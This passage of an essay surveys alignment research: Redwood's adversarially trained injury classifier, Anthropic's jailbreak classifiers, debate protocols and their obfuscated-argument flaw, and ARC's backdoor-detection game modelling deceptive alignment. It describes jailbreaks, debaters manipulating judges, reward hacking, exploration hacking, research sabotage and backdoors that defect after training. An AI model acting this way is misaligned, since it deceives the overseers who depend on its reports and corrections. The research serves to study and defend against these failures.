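The training had not removed the blatant failures either. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a continuation in which a character dies suddenly and gruesomely. The classifier assigned a 0.10 percent chance of an injury, low enough to let the sentence through.

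Redwood suspected that even the doubling overstated the improvement. The classifier might have learned to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks, which would make those attacks harder without making the classifier better at recognising injuries. The researchers had also told contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text, so contractors wrote borderline cases, and the classifier got little training on the blatant failures that mattered most. The team had updated the classifier only once during the final round, which let contractors reuse the same tricks.

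The classifier's failures were unlike the catastrophes that worry Christiano and Redwood. The classifier failed when it didn't understand that a passage described an injury, whereas in those catastrophes the AI succeeds at something difficult, such as hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false information. An AI able to do this should find it easy to refrain, if training gives it a reason to. Redwood concluded that it should have chosen a task where failing required skill. A larger classifier would probably have missed fewer injuries, but it would not have taught the team much about alignment.

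Redwood did not claim to have shown that adversarial training can't work, because its own mistakes could explain the result. In ARC's game, by contrast, one plausible failure story is enough to reject a training method. A sentence that gets past Redwood's classifier is enough to reject that classifier, but the same method might still succeed with a larger network or better attacks.

Before the results came in, a machine-learning researcher whose doctoral thesis dealt with worst-case assumptions discussed the project with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and predicted that full robustness was impossible for language models with the techniques then available. He also predicted that even a fairly restricted attacker would defeat any defence that kept good accuracy. He still thought the attempt worthwhile because Redwood would learn interesting things from it. He had once entered a similar competition,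 "totally failed", and considered the time well spent. The results agree with his prediction about full robustness, although one project with a small classifier is weak evidence about what was possible.

### How many clean tests are enough?

The worst-case target gave Redwood an unusually plain goal. Nobody had to decide how many injuries were acceptable, and a single injury showed that the team had not finished. But finding none in the test would not have shown that Redwood had succeeded.

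Suppose a system fails at random with probability p on each test. The chance that it passes N independent tests is (1 − p)^N. Rates that would make a clean record very unlikely can be ruled out, and the usual convention is to rule out those that give it less than a 5 percent chance. The limit is where

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N.

By the statistical rule of three, zero failures on 100,000 snippets would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. Redwood's final classifier failed twice, which raises that limit to about 6.3 in 100,000, or one in 16,000. Ziegler and colleagues point out that their best classifier made two errors and their worst made three, so the test was far too small to rank them.

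Larger tests soon become unaffordable. Redwood estimated that labelling 30,000 snippets would cost about $10,000. At that price:

- To support a failure rate below one in a million, a team needs 3 million clean tests, at a cost of about $1 million.
- To support a rate below one in ten billion, it needs 30 billion clean tests, at a cost of about $10 billion.

Bayesian statistics does not remove the difficulty. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what someone believes about p before the test, and updates it with the results. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when a test finds no failures. A common prior that treats every value of p as equally likely gives a 95 percent limit of about 3/N, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 1.9/N. They recommend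 priors that express real information about the problem. Someone who already understood how a network avoided injuries could reasonably believe in a very low failure rate after a modest test. But if that person believed the rate was one in ten billion after 100,000 tests, nearly all the support for that belief would come from their prior understanding of the network.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble later use. Redwood's classifier missed about 0.08 percent of injuries, and the story model introduced injuries about 2.4 percent of the time, so about 0.002 percent of all snippets contained an injury that the classifier missed. If the same classifier were used with a model that introduces injuries half the time, that figure would rise to about 0.04 percent, even if the classifier missed the same share of them. It could rise much further if the new model introduced kinds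 of injuries that the classifier handles badly. A developer who reuses the classifier in another system therefore has to test it again.

Deliberate search is a much cheaper way to find failures. Redwood estimated that a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8, compared with $10,000 by random sampling. Most of the saving comes from the deliberate search, not the tool, since contractors without the tool needed only seven minutes more on average. But a search that finds nothing shows only that these people failed with these methods in the time they had. It doesn't put a limit like 3/N on the failure rate, because attackers don't choose their examples at random.

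Some failures may be impossible to find by searching for inputs that cause them. Redwood gave the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees a valid record of Bitcoin transactions long enough to show that the year is 2030. An attacker could know about this rule and still be unable to produce the record, because that would take too much computation. Redwood hoped that attackers might instead describe such an input without constructing it, an approach called relaxed adversarial training. ARC tried to address the same problem by estimating the probability of rare outputs without finding inputs that cause them.

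### Classifiers since Redwood's

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI disputes the hope that models would become robust as they became more capable. It points out that attackers had found serious weaknesses even in systems that play board games better than any human, and suggests that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average ability. Such a lag would be a problem for both halves of Christiano's plan, since the overseer is probably a trained network too, and training pushes the model towards whatever the overseer wrongly approves.

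AI companies have since used classifiers in practice, with a less demanding goal. In early 2025 Anthropic described classifiers that screened its model's conversations for help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. It focused on universal jailbreaks, single methods of attack that defeat the safeguards on most forbidden questions. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version without finding one. That version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built another, which cut the success rate of a large set of automated attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The new version refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests than the unguarded model and needed about 24 percent more computation.

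These classifiers held out far longer than Redwood's, but the comparison is loose. Anthropic's testers had to defeat the safeguards on a whole series of questions, while Redwood's contractors needed only one bad sentence. Under Redwood's rule, the 4.4 percent success rate for attacks in automated tests would also have been a failure. When Anthropic opened the newer version to the public for a week that February, four people got past all eight levels of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

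## Debate between AI systems, from theorem to counterexample to repair

A classifier can only enforce judgements that its overseers can make. Debate is a proposal for extending those judgements to questions too hard for the overseers alone. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the one the judge prefers. Theorists proved what this could achieve in an ideal setting, then found a way for a dishonest debater to win in a realistic one. They have since changed the rules twice to prevent it.

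### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out rules for a debate between two AI systems. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover things such as beaches and prices, but the debate follows a single line of argument until one side has no answer. If both sides argue well, the result is evidence about the arguments they left out, much as one game between strong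 Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a particular setting. In their own small test, debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else of the image. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four.

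### What perfect debaters could prove

To find out how much a weak judge could learn this way, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as n³. They then considered PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve when its memory is limited in the same way, however long it runs. Their theorem is:

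- For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate of polynomial length, gives the right answer.

Without an opponent to point out mistakes, the same judge could check only answers that come with a short proof. Most computer scientists believe this covers far fewer problems.

Counting prime numbers shows how the judge can check a large claim with little work. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She must also say how many are below 500,000, which commits her to a count for each half of the range. At least one of the two counts is false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After at most 20 halvings, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice gives the right total, Bob has no winning reply.

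The judge does some addition and one check, but Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and in general he can only learn that by counting the primes himself. The theorem allows for this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called their result an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They left open what happens when an honest debater lacks the computing power to refute a lie.

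### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano's 2020 *Debate update* reported on trials in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

The trials resembled ARC's later game, except that people had to carry out the strategies. When dishonest debaters succeeded by being evasive, the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and carried one into the next round. When dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words, the researchers added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later debate. Because people can't be copied, they proposed questioning a teammate who had read only the earlier part. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also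 extends the theorem to a class of problems that theorists believe is larger than PSPACE.

The researchers had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many steps. Both debaters know that some step must be wrong, but neither can tell which one.

Formal logic gives a simple recipe for defending a false statement F. The debater picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is. So exactly one of the two is wrong, and someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater then splits each claim again, using a new statement each time, and after ten rounds has 1,024 steps with exactly one flaw.

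If a judge checks one of N such steps at random, the chance of catching the flaw is 1/N, or about 0.1 percent here. If the judge checks m different steps, the chance is m/N, so a judge who checks 100 steps still misses the flaw about 90 percent of the time. To be 95 percent sure of finding it, the judge has to check 95 percent of the steps. A debater who wins whenever the checked step looks right would win 1,023 of every 1,024 debates with this lie, so training would reinforce it.

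The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. In one honest argument about physics, the debaters had expanded less than half of the tree of claims and already had about 30. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument contains a mistake somewhere, which is also what an honest opponent would say of an obfuscated argument. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell the two apart, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one.

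Some arguments avoid this problem because they can tolerate mistakes. Suppose a conclusion is false only if at least 10 percent of its supporting steps are wrong. If it is false, 30 random checks will find a wrong step about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust arguments that were either robust in this way or small enough to search. They believed that many important decisions had no such argument to support them.

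In terms of complexity, this was a much weaker result. If the debaters have to run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions about problems in MA, the class of problems for which there is a short proof that a fast checker can verify with the help of random numbers. Christiano and his colleagues at ARC later argued that even trustworthy debate would not be enough to solve ELK.

Irving and others had identified part of the problem in theory years earlier, when they pointed out that optimal play might require too much computation in some cases. In the trials, researchers found that a dishonest person could often create such a case on purpose, in ordinary language, and make it look like honest argument. This gives some support to both sides of the dispute about method, because theorists identified the weakness before anyone had an AI system that could debate, but researchers learned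 how easily a liar could exploit it only after people tried the game.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) aimed to let an honest debater win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. They also wanted the amount of human judgement to stay fixed as the problem grew.

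In the simplest version of their protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and a human judge checks only that step. If Alice's argument has 1,024 steps, an honest Bob can check them all by predicting how the judge would rule on each, then point to the flaw. This takes Bob about as much work as Alice put into the argument, and the judge makes only one judgement.

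The rule also deals with many obfuscated arguments. A standard test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has factors, though nobody has published them. Under the old rules, Alice could falsely claim that it had no factors below some number X and none above it, then keep splitting each range. Bob could not reliably choose the false half without factoring the number. Under the new rules, Alice has to write out the check for every possible factor, which no computer could finish.

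For a computation of T steps in which each question put to a person has length l, the theorem is:

- The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps.
- The judge needs on the order of l log T steps, plus a fixed number of human judgements.
- The honest debater always wins.

Computer scientists already had ways for a weak verifier to check a powerful prover, but the central theorems behind them fail when the computation consults a black box, such as a person whose judgement nobody can write as code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by making two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends another approach, which uses a single prover, to computations that consult a black box.

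People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol treats human judgement as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because she thinks its method is flawed. She has to predict what share of people would agree with her, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

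This version assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, which limits how errors accumulate. Changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ must change the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K², so for a computation of 10,000 steps, the method saves human effort only if K is far below 100. If small changes at every step could add up to a different conclusion, K would be on the order of 10,000 and the method would save no effort.

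The number of judgements can be fixed and still be large. When K is 1, the published protocol tests whether Alice's prediction is within 1/600 of the true share, and its formula requires about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. The researchers' computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical design might need far fewer samples, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the method is practical.

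The more serious limitation is that Alice must be able to write an argument that a person could check in full. An AI system may reach a conclusion through learned shortcuts that would take an enormous number of steps to explain. If its reasoning takes 10,000 steps and the human version grows as the cube of that number, a person would need a trillion steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* returns to recursive debate for this reason, but there the debaters examine only a small part of the argument, which brings back the problem of the hidden flaw.

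### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. He only has to give reasonable estimates of where it might be. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets on whether that probability is too high or too low, and divides the question into subclaims.
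3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of the subclaims being true or false. These estimates imply a new probability for the question itself, which settles the bet.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 with it, starting from the probability that Bob gave it.
5. In the last round, a human judgement settles the bet.

At the start, Alice also receives a reward that depends on how closely Bob's estimate agrees with her answer. Bob loses whatever she wins from a bet, and the amount depends on how wrong he was.

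Suppose Alice makes a false claim and supports it with 100 subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is certainly false and that each subclaim is 99 percent likely to be true. His estimates are consistent because he also says that exactly one subclaim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and bets that 99 percent is too low, she gains 0.01 when it is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Her average gain is

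0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Betting that 99 percent is too high also earns nothing on average, although this lie would have succeeded 99 times in 100 under the old rules. Alice gets no reward for her original answer either, because Bob rejected it.

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and her conclusion requires every one of them. Bob again says that exactly one is false. Alice can win her bet every time, but she gains only 0.01 because each of his estimates is nearly right, even though his conclusion is completely wrong.

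The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that don't depend too delicately on their parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong,

the probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρε.

For the argument that needs all 100 subclaims, ρ is 100, since a 1 percent chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Evidence that accumulates is more stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug works, and 600 of 900 do. At least 150 of the 600 would have to be wrong to put the majority in doubt. If each is wrong with probability ε, the expected number of wrong ones is 600ε, so the chance of reaching 150 is at most 600ε/150 = 4ε, and ρ is 4.

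The theorem has two parts. Let d be the depth of the debate and η a small margin that Bob can reduce by using more computation:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to the probability that her answer is correct, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus η.

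An Alice who is right 90 percent of the time can therefore be limited to about nine tenths of what an honest one could earn. Stability matters only for the first part, because the judge may reject a true argument if it is unstable, but instability does not help a false argument win. Mathematical proofs may often be too unstable for this protocol, since one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to support mathematical claims with proofs that a computer can check.

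The rewards become very small in deep debates. With ρ at 4 and d at 5, the honest strategy is guaranteed only 1/4,096 of a point. Training would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal, compared with on the order of 100,000 if it chose at random among ten subclaims in each of five rounds. The limit on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. This is a proven upper limit, not a measurement of the computation Bob uses, but it explains why the theorem treats q as a small fixed number.

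### What kind of guarantee this is

Prover-estimator debate responds to a worst-case objection with a guarantee that is partly average-case. The guarantee covers every strategy Alice might use, but it describes her average reward over questions drawn from a stated distribution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they do not prove that the judge can identify the right debater on every question. They believe an average-case analysis is necessary, though they have not proved that it is.

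A second theorem connects the rewards to training. It applies to any equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy, Bob gives nearly his best response, and Alice could not do much better by committing to something else. Alice then answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, provided that her arguments are answerable and stable on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ε at 1 percent, ρ at 4 and d at 5, the theorem guarantees accuracy above 95 percent only if each assumption fails on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million. A developer would have trouble confirming such low failure rates by testing, for the same reason that Redwood could not confirm a very low failure rate by sampling.

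The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, not that ordinary training can find him. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Nobody could do this on a hard question, because finding the true answers would take exponential computation.

An early version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. The revised version appeared in July 2026, about a year after the original. The claim was exact enough for other people to locate the error and agree on a correction, whereas disputes about whether a failure story is plausible are rarely resolved so clearly.

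### The premises a theorem does not supply

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what else a developer would have to show. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, perhaps by reporting false results.

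They assumed that a protocol like prover-estimator debate would deal with obfuscated arguments. The developer would still need evidence for several other premises:

- Training has to reach good play. It may settle on a poor strategy, or the model may deliberately avoid trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice, keep training Bob against her, and see whether her reward falls.
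- Human judges' systematic errors have to be small. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a bias that always favours the same kind of false claim will not. Training would also use AI models that imitate human judges, and those have to be accurate as well.
- Step-by-step argument has to lead to the truth. Some expert knowledge comes from experience and may be hard to defend in steps. A dishonest debater might also use a word in different senses in different branches of an argument, which prover-estimator debate does not check.
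- Most of the relevant questions need stable arguments, or the protocol will be safe but not very useful. Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to support this and left the space for evidence blank.
- The model has to stay honest after training. They propose to keep debating its answers and retraining it while it is in use.
- The setting has to be low-stakes, so that a few wrong actions cannot cause a disaster.

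Developers could test the human judges on mathematics problems with known answers, but good results there might not carry over to questions without known answers. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) challenges the assumption about judges. Its instructions to debaters keep the evidence, citations and conclusion of each speech the same, but vary the style used to connect them. If a change of style alone can change the verdict, the judge is responding to something other than the evidence.

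Buhl and colleagues would make the setting low-stakes by running the agent in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. The agent would send back a research paper, which a separate version of the model would check through repeated debates. The developers would then reset the datacentre. They would also have to show that sabotage required more bad actions than the agent's error rate allowed.

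Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1 percent of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad ones. If errors occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in one run is below one in a million. But an average of 1 percent over 100 runs allows 1,000 bad actions, and a deceptive model might concentrate them in a single run. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop it from coordinating between runs, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

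The safety case sketch for debate concludes that its argument is not strong with current techniques and does not cover high-stakes settings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a broader objection to safety cases in alignment. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. Even so, the sketch is useful for judging the theory, because it separates what the theorem would prove from what a developer would have to learn by experiment.

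### What trained debaters do

Experiments with language models have produced mixed results. An early attempt to train models to debate did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, with models trained by debating copies of themselves. As of 2025, according to Buhl and colleagues, debate had helped mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text only they could read, and had not reliably helped when they differed from the judge only in being more capable.

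Later work suggests that the judge has to be good enough to follow the argument. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer unopposed. In 2026 tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate did better only when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability. The successful pairs included Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. These judges were not much weaker than the debaters, so the results provide little evidence about people judging systems much more capable than themselves.

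Researchers can imitate some of the pressure of training without changing a model's weights by generating several answers and keeping the one that does best in debate. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* reports that choosing the best of ten raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percent, although some debaters learned to exploit the judge. More rounds of debate reduced that problem. Improving both debaters helped no more, within the margin of error, than improving only the one that proposed answers against a fixed critic. If this holds more widely, much of the benefit comes from having a critic at all, rather than from the contest between two improving opponents that the theory relies on.

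Google DeepMind tested debate during training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one AI model scores another's work. Reward hacking means earning high scores without doing the task well. One model, Alice, solved competition mathematics problems, and another, Bob, criticised her solutions. A language model read the exchange and decided whether Alice was right, which determined the reward. The researchers withheld the correct answers from debate training and used them to measure whether higher rewards meant better solutions.

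When Alice trained without an opponent, her rewards kept rising, but her accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With Bob present, her accuracy rose further and then levelled off. In a post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that debate closed about 45 percent of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's decisions alone and training on correct answers. If those peaks were 60 and 80 percent, for example, debate would reach about 69 percent.

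Bob also learned to manipulate the judge. He wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs with no length limit on his visible criticism, he fooled the judge so often that accuracy collapsed. A debate prompt in the paper sets a limit of 150 words, not counting private reasoning. Another group saw similar behaviour in July 2026, when its critic learned to attack correct solutions with harsh, baseless objections. Alice's counterpart in that experiment still became more accurate.

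Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some dishonesty from Bob because they discard his criticism after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts. But they worry that limiting the length of his criticism might also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake. The limit worked for this judge on these problems, but the theory doesn't predict whether it would work for others.

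The experiment supports debate as a way to get better training signals from an imperfect judge. It does not test the repair for obfuscated arguments, because Bob criticised a complete solution and the debaters did not divide it into ever smaller claims. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, came closer to testing it with the first end-to-end version of prover-estimator debate, which they trained by reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theorem's assumptions, but the incentives still went wrong. This does not contradict the theorem, which describes play at equilibrium, but it does count against the premise that ordinary training will reach that equilibrium.

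## Detecting hidden triggers in a function

Debate can only reward what a model does during training, so a model that recognised training could argue honestly there and behave differently once people relied on it. ARC studied this possibility through a mathematical game about backdoors. The game used exact definitions instead of the failure stories in ARC's earlier work, which allowed ARC to prove when a defender wins and when no fast defender can.

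### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger and normally on almost everything else. For example, someone might alter a language model so that it obeys harmful requests whenever the prompt contains a certain password.

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system works out what its developers are training it to do, and does it well unless it finds clues that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats this as a special kind of backdoor. The cooperative model the developers wanted corresponds to the original function, and the deceptive model to the backdoored one. The trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating, such as a news report too recent to have appeared in training.

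An attacker installs a backdoor on purpose, whereas deceptive alignment would come from ordinary training. The analogy between them therefore treats training as an opponent, which Hilton (2024), in a short talk on the work, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, called a worst-case assumption about the training process. A defence that works against every attacker would also work against whatever training produces, but only if training is subject to the same limits as the attacker.

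### Inspecting a model before use

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show how a dishonest company could keep secret control over the model's decisions. With the right key, the company could get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

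They proved two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. First, for any kind of model, if the bank can run the model but not look inside it, the bank cannot find even one input on which the model differs from an honest one. Second, for certain simple networks built on random features, the bank cannot tell whether there is a backdoor even if it sees every weight and all the training data. To plant this second kind of backdoor, the company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers.

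These results rule out a general method for certifying that a model has no backdoor. But a developer may not need one, because it would be enough to notice a trigger when it arrives and refuse to act on the output. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that adding random noise to each input can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the inputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) develops a more general theory of detecting triggers as they arrive.

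### The rules of the game

The functions in the game take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. All of them belong to an agreed class, such as decision trees of a certain size. A round goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f*. It must disagree with f on x*, but the probability that it disagrees with f on a random input from D must be at most ε.
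4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins if it accepts the original function or rejects the backdoored one. It also wins if it receives a function that breaks the rule in step 3.

The defender has a full description of the function it receives and can draw more inputs from D, but it never sees the other function for comparison. Guessing wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

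In ARC's earlier game, people had to judge whether a failure story was plausible. Here, they can prove a claim that a defence works, or refute it by finding an attack that brings the defence's winning rate below the claimed level.

### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be hopeless even for very simple functions. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and each function in the class returns 1 on a single special input and 0 on the rest. The attacker picks a function at random and gets the one whose special input is 413. The attacker then names 413 as the trigger and offers a backdoored function whose special input is 702. The two functions agree on 998 inputs and disagree on the trigger, as the rules require.

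The defender receives either the first function with a random input or the second function with 413. In both cases, it almost always gets a function that has one special input, along with a different input on which that function returns 0. The defender can do little better than guess, because the attacker has removed an exception instead of adding one.

Now suppose the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to the original function. If the original's special input is 413 and the trigger turns out to be 58, the backdoored function has to return 1 on 58, so 58 must be its special input. The defender can reject whenever the input it is given is the special one, and win 99.9 percent of the time.

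This rule is a retreat from the pure worst case. The guarantee covers every distribution, every original function and every backdoored function, but it only averages over triggers. For a given defence, it requires that for every D and f,

the average over x* of (the defender's chance of winning against the best f*) ≥ 1 − δ.

A defence could fail every time on a few rare triggers and still meet this condition.

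ARC accepted the rule because an attacker with no limits always wins. It would have preferred to tell the two functions apart by something in the model's reasoning, such as a step that checks whether training is still going on, but found this hard to formalise. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), by contrast, the attacker can choose particular inputs but not the distribution, so neither definition is simply stricter than the other.

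### Defence by voting

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is and determines how many examples a learner needs.

Suppose loan applicants have scores from 1 to 1,000, all equally common. Each function in the class approves scores at or above some cutoff and rejects the rest, with an exception for at most one score. The class has VC dimension 3 because its functions can label any three scores in all eight ways, but can't approve the lowest and third-lowest of any four scores while rejecting the other two.

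The original function has a cutoff of 600 and no exception. The trigger is 137, so the attacker's function also approves an applicant with that score. A defender who receives this function and the score 137 can proceed as follows:

1. Draw 200 random scores and record what the function does with each.
2. Learn a new function from those 200 examples alone, using a plain cutoff if one fits, and see what it does with 137.
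3. Repeat this 25 times with fresh scores, and reject if most of the new functions disagree with the one received.

The probability that a set of 200 draws misses 137 is 0.999^200, or about 82 percent. The examples then fit a cutoff near 600, so the new function rejects the applicant whom the attacker's function approves. In the other 18 percent of cases, the new function may copy the exception. The attacker succeeds only if at least 13 of the 25 sets include 137, and the probability of that is about 1 in 7,500.

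Small samples matter because a set of 2,000 draws would include the trigger about 86 percent of the time. The defender could check all 1,000 possible scores here, but voting also works when there are too many inputs to list.

For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues proved that:

- a voting defence wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε;
- an attacker can hold any defence to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or to one half if that is larger.

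The attacker chooses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, gives d − 1 of them probability ε each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The attacker then labels the d − 1 inputs at random. If the trigger is one of them, the attacker reverses its label and leaves the others unchanged. Because the labels were random, the reversed one does not stand out.

A reliable defence is therefore possible only when ε is small compared with 1/d. ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network where d is a billion, the formula guarantees a 99 percent winning rate only if the two functions disagree on fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion.

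ARC considers a condition of this kind reasonable. If the deceptive and cooperative models disagreed much more often than once in d inputs, they would disagree during training, and training would remove the deception. This argument assumes that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Even then, a model that defected once in 100 billion inputs would probably not do so during training on a billion examples, yet the formula would guarantee the defender only 85 percent.

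### When the defender has limited time

The learning method behind these guarantees takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders that must run in polynomial time, against attackers whose ε is below some polynomially small limit.

Some classes are efficiently learnable, which means that a fast algorithm can use random examples to learn any function in the class to any desired accuracy, with high probability. The defender can use that algorithm to run the voting method in polynomial time, so any efficiently learnable class can also be defended efficiently.

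A class of functions can be defended against backdoors even if no fast algorithm can learn it. Consider 2^n functions with random outputs. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a backdoored function close enough to the original, and the defender can safely accept every function. But no fast algorithm can learn one of these functions from examples, because the outputs in the examples don't help it predict the others.

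The attacker cannot add a backdoor in this example, so Christiano and colleagues also considered a version where each function can list one exception. The attacker can then add a backdoor, but the defender can read the listed exception. Both examples are artificial, and the proof gives every program access to a shared source of random answers, which real programs lack. The paper leaves open whether any natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

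Decision trees come closer to a natural example. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that comes after k reads receives a fraction 2^-k of them. The defender runs the tree once and rejects the input if the tree read too many bits.

Suppose the trigger passes through *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the backdoored one. The answers fix at most *a* + *b* bits of the input, so at least a fraction 2^-(*a*+*b*) of all inputs follow the same two paths, and the trees disagree on all of them. A backdoor can therefore affect very few inputs only if *a* + *b* is large.

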